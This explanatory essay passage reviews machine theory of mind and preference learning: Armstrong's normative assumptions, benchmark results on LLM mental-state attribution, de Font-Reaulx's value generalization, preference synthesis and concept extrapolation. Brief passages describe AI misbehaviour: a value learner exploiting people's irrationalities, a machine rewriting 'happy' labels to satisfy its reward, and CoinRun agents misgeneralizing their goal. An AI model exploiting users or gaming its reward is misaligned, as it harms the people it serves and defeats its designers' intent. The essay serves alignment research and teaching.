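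Racial bias and hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one knew all along, seem to have little in common with anchoring. If some biases resemble tastes more than they resemble other biases, a machine that has learned to recognise anchoring will have learned little about racial prejudice. It might also start to treat a taste, such as a liking for nuts, as an error. Armstrong suggests that this resemblance could arise because the brain uses the same machinery for different purposes. The moral concern with purity, for example, reuses part of disgust.

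People don't always agree on what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference. *Three anchorings number attitude and taste* describes chocolates that differ in one detail and sell at different prices as a result. The post treats the effect of an irrelevant number as clearly a bias and the effect of a delicious taste as clearly a preference, but considers a third case debatable.

A machine in the pessimistic scenario would agree with people about the labelled examples and go wrong elsewhere, and each correction would help only with similar cases. Armstrong argues that making the machine smarter would not solve this, because even an ideal reasoner will misclassify ambiguous photographs without enough labelled examples of them. Giving the machine a library would not help much either, because interpreting what people wrote requires the theory of mind that the machine is still learning. For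 example, someone who reads a remark by Herodotus that civil strife is worse than war asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since.

The machine could instead try to learn that theory of mind directly. Armstrong imagines a "Human Agency Interpreter", the part of a person that works out what other people want. If a few examples were enough to isolate it, the machine could apply it to anyone. In the pessimistic scenario, the interpreter is entangled with the rest of the brain, and nobody could find it without already having a human theory of mind.

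### The alien who believes only public emotion

Armstrong later illustrated how a wrong starting assumption could survive any amount of evidence. He imagined an alien who studies people and notices that what they say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. In her species, sincere statements are public and emotional, so she assumes the same is true of people.

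She finds plenty of support. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private. Because they also fawn over the powerful, she concludes that the praise is sincere. When someone calmly writes that strong emotions are authentic, she thinks the writer has accidentally revealed a little of the truth.

People then try to correct her. If they explain her mistake calmly and in private, she politely agrees and ignores them, because she believes that such statements mean nothing. If they shout the correction in public, other people shout the opposite. The shouted corrections also sound odd, because people planned them calmly in private. She concludes that people are also insincere when they make a public, emotional show of an opinion they hold calmly in private. She is right, since they were only acting emotional, but this gives her another reason to reject the correction.

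Several readers of Armstrong's post thought its nonhuman character was overconfident, and that someone who knew so little about another species should be too uncertain to act. Armstrong replied that the character's predictions of human behaviour might be excellent, perhaps better than people's own. This is a good reply, because ordinary uncertainty shrinks as predictions succeed. To remain uncertain, she would have to doubt something her predictions can't test.

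Another reader argued that the fault lay in her starting template. A machine needs labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and these would presumably also show it whom to trust. If a designer instead gives it a fixed template of a noisily rational person and the best fit is absurd, the designer needs a better template. This is consistent with Armstrong's view that everything depends on the starting assumptions, but it suggests that a designer could prevent this particular mistake with one label.

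A third proposal was that the alien find a fact people have a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This would help her with facts. But to know that someone has a motive to lie, she has to know something about what he wants, and she can't check a statement about a desire the way she can check a statement about where he was on Tuesday.

Designers can also decide in advance what counts as a correction. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a volume of workshop papers, describes SAMI, a Georgia Tech program that introduces online students to others with similar interests. SAMI may read that a student is a researcher in Atlanta who was born in Seoul, and record Seoul as his current location. When he objects, it traces the error, changes the record and explains what it did. Its designers built it to accept calm corrections.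 This works well for locations, because the student is almost certainly right about where he is. It would be a much stronger assumption that a person is always right about what she wants.

### What human text supplies

Novels, letters, advice columns and court reports are full of statements about what people felt and why they acted, such as "she slammed the door because she was angry" or "he said he was happy for his brother but wasn't". A language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of such text, so it has to learn when people use words like "angry", "wanted" and "by mistake". It therefore gets a large number of Armstrong's labels, although nobody chose them for this purpose.

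His objection to the library still applies. A model that has learned when people call someone angry may not have learned when she is angry. But if a designer asks the model what a character wanted, its answer will resemble what a person would say, which is roughly what the Human Agency Interpreter would provide. The designer can then add a short normative assumption, that people are usually right about such things. This could achieve much of what Armstrong hoped to achieve with a few labels.

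This depends on whether language models reproduce people's attributions. The early evidence came mainly from false-belief tests like the one about Maxi and his chocolate. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski used forty new tests, written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman had already shown that such results could be fragile. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often failed such altered versions.

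*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that accuracy also fell on questions about what one person thinks another believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the internet contains many copies of these tests with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training. Researchers have therefore looked for harder, less familiar tests.

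### Tests of newer models

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted 46 kinds of psychological test into 8,513 multiple-choice items and gave them to 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored more than 80%. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. Many questions in the older kinds of test were so easy that they no longer distinguished good models from bad ones.

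Questions about what another person can perceive were much harder, with a median accuracy of about 20%. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. The models must have favored particular wrong answers, or else something about the questions caused the errors.

The models' accuracy also varied across questions about desires. It averaged about 95% when a story involved several desires, but only about 60% on a test derived from Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment with broccoli and crackers. These averages understate what the best models can do because they include old and small models such as Llama-2-7B, which scored below 20% on the food test.

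Tong and colleagues took their correct answers from human annotators and experts, so a high score means a model agrees with people. GPT-5.1's score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used it to generate many of the questions and revised or discarded those where human annotators disagreed with its answers. Qwen3-Max didn't have this advantage and also scored above 80%.

A multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model can use what it infers. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which two language models have to choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one plays a surgeon and the other a chef, and the words are "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "house". Both players always know which of them knows the other's profession. If both do, they should choose "knife", which suits them both. If only the surgeon does, they should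 choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of knives or scalpels. If neither does, "house" is the best choice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the right word nearly 100% of the time, both when the two players were told each other's profession and when only one was. When only one player was told, most of the other 13 models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games, which is poor but better than the roughly 6% expected from random choice. The usual mistake was that the informed player didn't account for how little its partner had been told. People make a similar mistake when they expect Vicki to know where her sister moved the violin.

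When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models were much smaller, and each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and instruction type. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one strong model could do this than that strong models generally can.

### Agreeing with people about people

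In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that agreement and accuracy differ. They asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, then compared the predictions with what people chose and with the gamble that had the higher average payoff in each problem.

| Comparison | Correlation |
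|---|---|
| GPT-4o's predictions and the higher average payoff | 0.94 |
| People's real choices and the higher average payoff | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's predictions therefore described someone much more rational than a typical person. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices. These results come from prompts that told the model to reason step by step. Without such prompts, the predictions were noisier and didn't closely match either people's choices or the payoffs.

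Liu and colleagues then gave the models 47 choices that someone had made between sets of objects, and asked what each choice showed about that person's preferences. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97.

These findings are consistent if people also expect each other to be more rational than they are, as Baker and colleagues suggested. The model learned how people interpret choices, including a mistake most people make. The researchers think edited text may contribute to this mistake, because books and articles contain fewer reasoning errors than everyday life. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models might predict gambles better. But a designer who trained a model only to agree with people's attributions would have no reason to remove this error, because doing so would reduce agreement.

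### Learning what a traveller wants

To test whether a model attributes preferences correctly, researchers need to know the true preferences. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the traveller preferred. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

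They compared language models with people and with a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that starts with 624 possible sets of preferences and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule. The table shows the percentage of flights each predicted correctly. Choosing at random would get 33% right.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, as released | 37 | 37 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
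| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct recommendations | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Without special training, most of the models learned little after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that they often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. They have general knowledge about travellers but make poor use of evidence about a particular one.

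Imitating the Bayesian Assistant worked better than imitating an assistant that was always right, even though the Bayesian Assistant often recommends the wrong flight in early rounds. An assistant that already knows the traveller's preferences can recommend the right flight before any evidence for it appears in the conversation, so a model can't learn from it how to draw conclusions from evidence. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses, right or wrong, are reasonable given the traveller's choices so far. What the models learned also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online.

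However, the researchers had fixed the planner so that the simulated travellers always chose according to their preferences, and the models never had to distinguish a preference from a mistake. A real traveller who always books the cheapest flight and then regrets the early start would look the same as one who doesn't mind getting up early.

Conversation can provide more evidence of what someone wants than a choice alone. In the flight task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an assistant estimates how much a traveller cares about features such as price and airline from how they ask for a flight. A traveller who asks for "the one that gets in before lunch" reveals more than one who silently picks the same flight. The assistant can also ask questions. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and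 Ellis found that language models tended to ask uninformative questions. They added a program that estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about a shopper's preferences, then picks a good one. In a simplified online shop, this improved the recommendations and required fewer questions.

### Language models as part of an inverse planner

For their maze and food-truck tasks, Baker and colleagues specified by hand which mental states to consider and how likely each action would be given those states. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model does both, and a separate procedure combines its estimates using Bayes' rule.

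One of their stories concerns Kavya, a florist who sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them for a customer. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM first considers only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and it gives both answers a probability of 0.5. It scores this analysis by

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental states considered)

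where uncertainty is measured by entropy, here 0.693, and α sets the penalty for complexity. The penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she knew were damaged, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh. If a longer story still left the answer uncertain, the system would look at earlier events too.

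The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five sets of questions. GPT-4o was also the language model inside AutoToM.

| Question set | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 |

The improvement was largest on MMToM-QA, which has especially long descriptions, and smallest on BigToM, whose short stories GPT-4o already handled fairly well. GPT-4o evidently contained much of the necessary psychological knowledge but didn't combine it reliably. A version of AutoToM for which the researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand averaged 82.7%, only slightly better than AutoToM itself.

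AutoToM's planner is a language model trained on human text, which estimates how likely someone with a certain belief and goal is to act in a certain way. If its estimates assume people are more rational than they are, as GPT-4o's did with gambles, AutoToM will sometimes attribute a person's mistake to a preference, and Bayes' rule won't correct this. The five sets of questions would reveal the problem only if their characters made the kinds of mistakes real people make. The researchers also mention other faults, including irrelevant hypotheses and inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

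### Using what the machine has learned

A machine that understands a person correctly may still harm them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system that learns people's values also learns where they are irrational, and can use this to exploit them. For example, a machine that knows a woman buys a snack only because she gives in to temptation could suggest a route home that avoids the shop, or send her a discount voucher as she reaches it. Both actions require the same knowledge, so no test of theory of mind would distinguish a machine that helps her from one that exploits her.

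The coordination game does measure action, but its rules give the players a shared goal. A helper has to decide whose interests to serve and which of a person's conflicting desires should count, and it can't determine either from correct attributions alone.

### Which scenario the evidence favours

For ordinary attributions, the evidence favours Armstrong's optimistic scenario. Language models have learned categories such as anger, desire and false belief well enough to agree with people most of the time, without anyone having to define them. Much of the human theory of mind seems learnable from what people write, although Armstrong feared it might be too entangled with the rest of the brain to extract.

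The evidence doesn't show that a few labels are enough, because the models' training text contained an enormous number of them. That text discusses both anchoring and racial bias, so a model that recognises both may have learned them separately. Accuracy also drops between different questions about desire, as one would expect if models learned partly case by case, although the newest models may do this less.

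There is less reason to be optimistic that a model will attribute preferences correctly. The best results come from simulated people or stories whose authors decided what the characters believed and wanted. With real people, a model that learns from human labels will tend to repeat the mistakes its labellers share, unless other evidence corrects them. When people disagree about a case, such as the woman who eats cake every night, a model learns both opinions from the text.

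## Predicting what people want in situations nobody has observed

Language models learn people's psychological labels from situations that someone has already written about. But people also care about many things they have never encountered. For example, someone who has never seen a scorpion, and so has never run away from one, still doesn't want one in her bedroom.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. Even if a machine correctly infers every value that a person's behaviour reveals, it still has to predict the values that the behaviour doesn't reveal. (He uses "value" much as others use "preference".) The problem gets worse as machines become more powerful. A program that chooses the next song only has to predict a person's taste in music, while a machine that could transform the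 world would have to predict what that person would think of outcomes nobody has ever seen.

Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band she has never heard, because other people with similar tastes have heard it. This doesn't work for an outcome that has never happened, and it works badly when an outcome's value to someone depends on circumstances that few other people share.

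### Inferring one value from another

People can predict what someone wants even in situations nobody has observed. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and unhurt, and a scorpion would threaten both. Inverse planning explains an action as a means to something a person wants. De Font-Reaulx argues that many of the things people want are also means to other things they want, so an observer can infer some values from others.

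In his main example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. An observer can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. Conversely, if the observer already knows that she wants to avoid flu and that she believes the vaccine helps, he can predict that she'll want it even if she has never had a flu vaccine.

De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

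where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers every outcome x that o affects. The impact is the difference that o makes:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Here ¬ means "not", and P is the person's own estimate of how likely things are.

Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0. She believes that vaccination would reduce her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Her expected loss from flu is 1 with the vaccine and 4 without it, so the vaccine's impact is +3. If she dislikes the needle enough to give it an intrinsic value of −0.5, the vaccination is worth +2.5 to her. If she knows she is already immune, the vaccination doesn't change her risk and is worth −0.5.

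A machine that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer only that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. It might then offer her another injection after she had become immune. It also couldn't predict what she would think of a new nasal spray that reduced the risk to 0.05 without a needle. The formula gives the spray a value of +3.5 for her, so she should prefer it to the injection, although nobody has seen her choose a spray.

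De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected this kind of inference because they represent what people want with a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score. Such a function can record that Miriam values both the vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because it helps her avoid flu.

The formula above is simplified. People who carry cough sweets are more likely to have flu, so the formula implies that Miriam should avoid cough sweets. De Font-Reaulx's fuller version is based on what would happen if someone gave her the sweets, and that wouldn't make her ill.

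### What the inference depends on

Miriam's decision to get vaccinated shows that vaccination is worth more than 0 to her, but not why. Flu might be worth −10 to her, and she might expect the vaccine to cut her risk of catching it from 0.4 to 0.1. Or flu might be worth −30, and she might expect the vaccine to cut the risk only to 0.3. The impact is +3 in both cases. Now suppose someone invents an unpleasant treatment, with an intrinsic value of −6, that removes the risk. It would be worth −2 to her in the first case and +6 in the second. To predict whether she'd accept the treatment, the machine needs information about how much she believes the vaccine reduces her risk.

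The formula also doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, the formula reverses the value of everything else too. The machine still needs the normative assumption that she pursues what she values.

A machine also needs to know a person's basic values, and de Font-Reaulx's argument doesn't show how many of these people have. He rejects the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex, and cites many neuroscience studies that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. These studies support the view that people value many things as means. But his list of things people value includes freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. A machine could work out that a Liverpool supporter wants the team's best striker to recover from an injury, but it couldn't infer that she supports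 Liverpool from her wish to be healthy.

De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine with this kind of theory of mind could easily infer that people don't want catastrophes. He is probably right, because a catastrophe would damage nearly everything that anyone values. The machine could be wrong about several of Miriam's basic values and still reach the right answer. It would have more difficulty predicting whether she would want a drug that removed grief, because the drug would serve some of her values at the expense of others.

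De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief. In his example, a person values smoking because they think it hardly affects their health. Suppose smoking has an intrinsic value of +2 and a serious lung disease has a value of −50. The smoker thinks smoking doesn't change the probability of getting the disease, but it raises it by 0.1. Smoking is then worth +2 by the smoker's own probabilities and −3 by the correct ones. The formula uses the smoker's probabilities because it describes what people want. De Font-Reaulx thinks engineers and philosophers will have to work out together whether a helper should act on the +2 or the −3.

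### Intuition outside typical situations

De Font-Reaulx takes people's confident predictions about strangers as evidence that values have a structure a machine could use. Armstrong is less confident in such predictions outside familiar conditions. In *Is my result wrong?*, he says people's empathy and prediction modules work well only in typical situations, and he expects them to start failing if people can alter themselves at will, merge with AI systems, or create strange new beings.

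He uses "typical" broadly. He counts the *Star Trek* universe as typical because its aliens are slight variations on modern humans. He considers seventh-century China less typical because people there thought about hierarchy and good behaviour in ways that would seem very alien to us. But he still considers them very typical among all possible minds.

By this standard, a scorpion in the bedroom is a typical situation, even for someone who has never been in it, because it threatens an ordinary body in an ordinary way. People's success at predicting what someone wants in cases like this doesn't show that they could predict what she would want if she could make copies of herself. The formula doesn't help much either, because we would first have to know what counts as her health or survival once there were several of her.

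Armstrong thinks programmers pass this limit on to their machines. Because a clickbait detector depends on its programmers' judgement, he expects it to work poorly in new situations, and sometimes for people unlike the programmers. When a reader asked how he knew this, he pointed out that chess masters had not found chess easy to program, and that the resulting programs could not play other games. The chess example is only an analogy, and he agreed that experiments would be useful.

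### Adding up partial preferences

Armstrong had already proposed a way to build a more deliberate model of what a person wants. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inferring, but people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

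Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. These exist in a person's mental models, and each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, or walking down an alley with or without being mugged. Treating them as what the person wants requires a normative assumption, as it does for the proto-preferences he hoped to find in the brain.

At any moment a person is thinking about very few such comparisons, so the machine has to ask her about others. But a question can create a preference that wasn't there before. So Armstrong wants to use short hypothetical questions that influence her as little as possible and don't lead her through a long chain of reasoning.

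The machine then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. Armstrong suggests using a concept's connotations when the concept stops making sense. For instance, it may be unclear what "natural" food would be in a very different world, but people who want natural food often want it to be healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those qualities are easier to extend. He would give less weight to people's opinions about extreme situations, because people know little about such situations.

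Finally, the machine puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up, taking account of what the person wishes she wanted. Suppose the woman who eats cake every night has a craving for cake with a weight of +3 and a concern for her health with a weight of −2. The total is +1, so a helper would serve cake. If her wish to be free of the craving halves its weight, the total becomes −0.5 and the helper would serve fruit. If her wish reduces the weight by only a quarter, the total is +0.25 and the helper would still serve cake.

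Someone has to decide how much such a wish should count. Armstrong hopes that choices like this won't matter much, because he wants the method to avoid disasters rather than find the perfect answer. If a strange combination of preferences favoured killing everyone, for example, the person's strong preference against doing so would count heavily on the other side. This hope is reasonable for disasters, but in the cake example the choice could still matter.

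The proposal also handles false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine records that he wants happiness and respect. If dating that person would bring him neither, the machine steers him away. A helper that followed this rule would probably discourage the smoker too.

Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried it on a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

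### Steiner's doubts about the design

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about value learning, liked the proposal more than most but thought it had too many hand-designed parts. He compared it to early image recognition, in which researchers specified the features a program should look for. Much larger models with almost no hand-designed features eventually did better. He suspected a large model might also learn some of Armstrong's steps without anyone specifying them. Language models have since learned many everyday psychological categories in roughly this way.

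But Steiner didn't think that training a model to predict people would be enough. With sufficient resources, such a model would describe people in more and more physical detail, and might stop using the concepts in which people express what they want. For example, a woman may want to stay healthy without thinking about the condition of each organ. Today, it makes little difference whether a machine tries to keep her healthy or to keep her organs as they are. But if better artificial organs became available, she might gladly accept them, while a machine that had learned to preserve her organs would refuse.

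He also worried about letting people's opinions on how to combine their preferences change the result, because people often say things about this that would be disastrous if a machine took them literally. Armstrong's method would involve repeatedly asking for isolated judgements, without an overall model of the person that could show which ones to take seriously.

One commenter replied that people's brains also represent the world in different ways, yet travellers manage to learn what foreigners value. The commenter thought the main problem was generalisation, which machine-learning researchers have to solve anyway, and suggested that a machine could list the plausible ways to extend a person's values, find cases where these give different answers, and ask her about those cases. Steiner answered that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree completely about imaginary utopias, and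 that their answers to such questions are often contradictory and poorly thought out. The commenter's method seems good for finding out whether Miriam would like a nasal spray, but much less convincing for the distant future, where her answer might depend on how the machine phrased the question.

### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong later concentrated on one part of the problem, how to extend a concept when the world changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, he describes a machine that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on whether a picture is happy. The face and the word always match, so the machine can classify the pictures without distinguishing the two. Then it learns to change the words, and can produce an unsmiling face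 labelled "happy".

Armstrong calls this model splintering, because features that always occurred together no longer do. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation. His machine would detect the change and produce several candidates for what its reward meant, such as smiling faces or the word "happy". An ordinary learner may settle on one without detecting the alternatives. In a simple video game called CoinRun, for example, programs trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the programs still went right instead of going to the coin.

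Armstrong thinks finding the right hypothesis is harder than choosing it from the candidates. Suppose someone trains a machine on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that fits best is that people want more such videos. But he believes the machine could also find, fairly easily, the hypothesis that they want actual people to be happy, and certainly more easily than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He admits that he hasn't proved this.

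The machine could ask a person to choose between the candidates, but Armstrong regards this as a temporary solution for systems that are less intelligent than people. It could also look for a compromise, for example by adding the logarithms of how well an outcome satisfies each candidate, which penalises outcomes that neglect either one. If the machine can divide 100 units of effort between happy people and happy videos, a split of 99 to 1 scores about 4.6 and an even split scores about 7.8. The even split spends half the effort on videos that nobody needs, but it still leaves plenty of happy people.

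Filan objected that some candidate hypotheses leave no room for compromise. For example, he wants a high bank balance, but everything he has done so far also fits the hypothesis that he will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. After that point, the two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences.

Armstrong replied that nothing in Filan's behaviour suggests such a reversal, and that a machine should ignore it just as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow. He added that human preferences don't generally reverse like this, and that people would say they don't want them to. He accepted that what people would say is evidence only if one already assumes something about how their statements relate to what they want. The reply is convincing, but it means that concept extrapolation also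 depends on normative assumptions, which now have to exclude preferences that reverse in the future as well as preferences that are the reverse of what people pursue today.

Armstrong doesn't think theory can show whether concept extrapolation will succeed, but he finds some encouragement in history. The American Declaration of Independence said that "all men are created equal", and people later extended this idea to votes for women, which its drafters had not intended. Most people today would call this a good extension, but they judge it by values it helped to form. The example is therefore weak evidence that a machine's extensions would seem good to people alive now.

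### Whether preferences are the right thing to extend

All these proposals try to predict a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong target. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reason. They think people construct preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. Without these, a machine is unlikely to predict what people would endorse when they face new options.

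One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates each option by several different standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't complete the second step. For example, she may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

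De Font-Reaulx agrees that a machine should learn why people value things. But his formula and Armstrong's synthesis both add everything up into one number. If the woman can't compare freedom and security, any number the machine produces will depend on a comparison she can't make herself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that learned preferences carry over from one situation to another. Raters who train a language model usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions, so their judgements don't show what would be good for the user's life as a whole. What a person wants may also change as she gets older, takes up an art or adapts to bad conditions. A machine could aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This works for the smoker, but it doesn't help when a person's wants change without her having been mistaken before.

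They therefore propose that a general-purpose system should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what people want, and it is careful about extending their preferences from one context to another. It leaves hard choices to the person facing them and refuses to harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it doesn't try to maximise them.

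Armstrong could reply to both criticisms. He accepts that people have no fixed rate of exchange between, say, the *Mona Lisa* and human lives, but argues that nearly all the rates they might settle on would lead to a world with both art and people. He wanted a single utility function because he expected it to remain stable when a powerful system modified itself, not because he thought people had one. These replies address the worry that his method would produce terrible outcomes, but they don't help the woman decide whether to emigrate.

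The ideal of a good assistant also has to work in situations without precedent. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong described corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it, as an extension of the idea of a well-intentioned assistant. If so, designers who choose this ideal still have to extrapolate a concept. People know what it means for an assistant to respect someone's autonomy when booking a flight, but they know much less about what it would mean if the assistant could predict that person's decision before they had thought about it. The ideal's advantage is that an assistant that leaves decisions to people has to predict less about what they want.

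Researchers have continued to develop this criticism. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, stresses that some kinds of preference reflect people's needs and desires better than others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when their designers intend to represent a variety of values.

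*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a further problem: people form some of their preferences while using an AI system. A system that satisfies what they say they want may be respecting their choices, or it may have shaped them. Suppose a machine predicts that a woman will enjoy living with an artificial companion, and a year later she does. Her satisfaction doesn't show whether the prediction was right about her all along or the companion changed what she wants.
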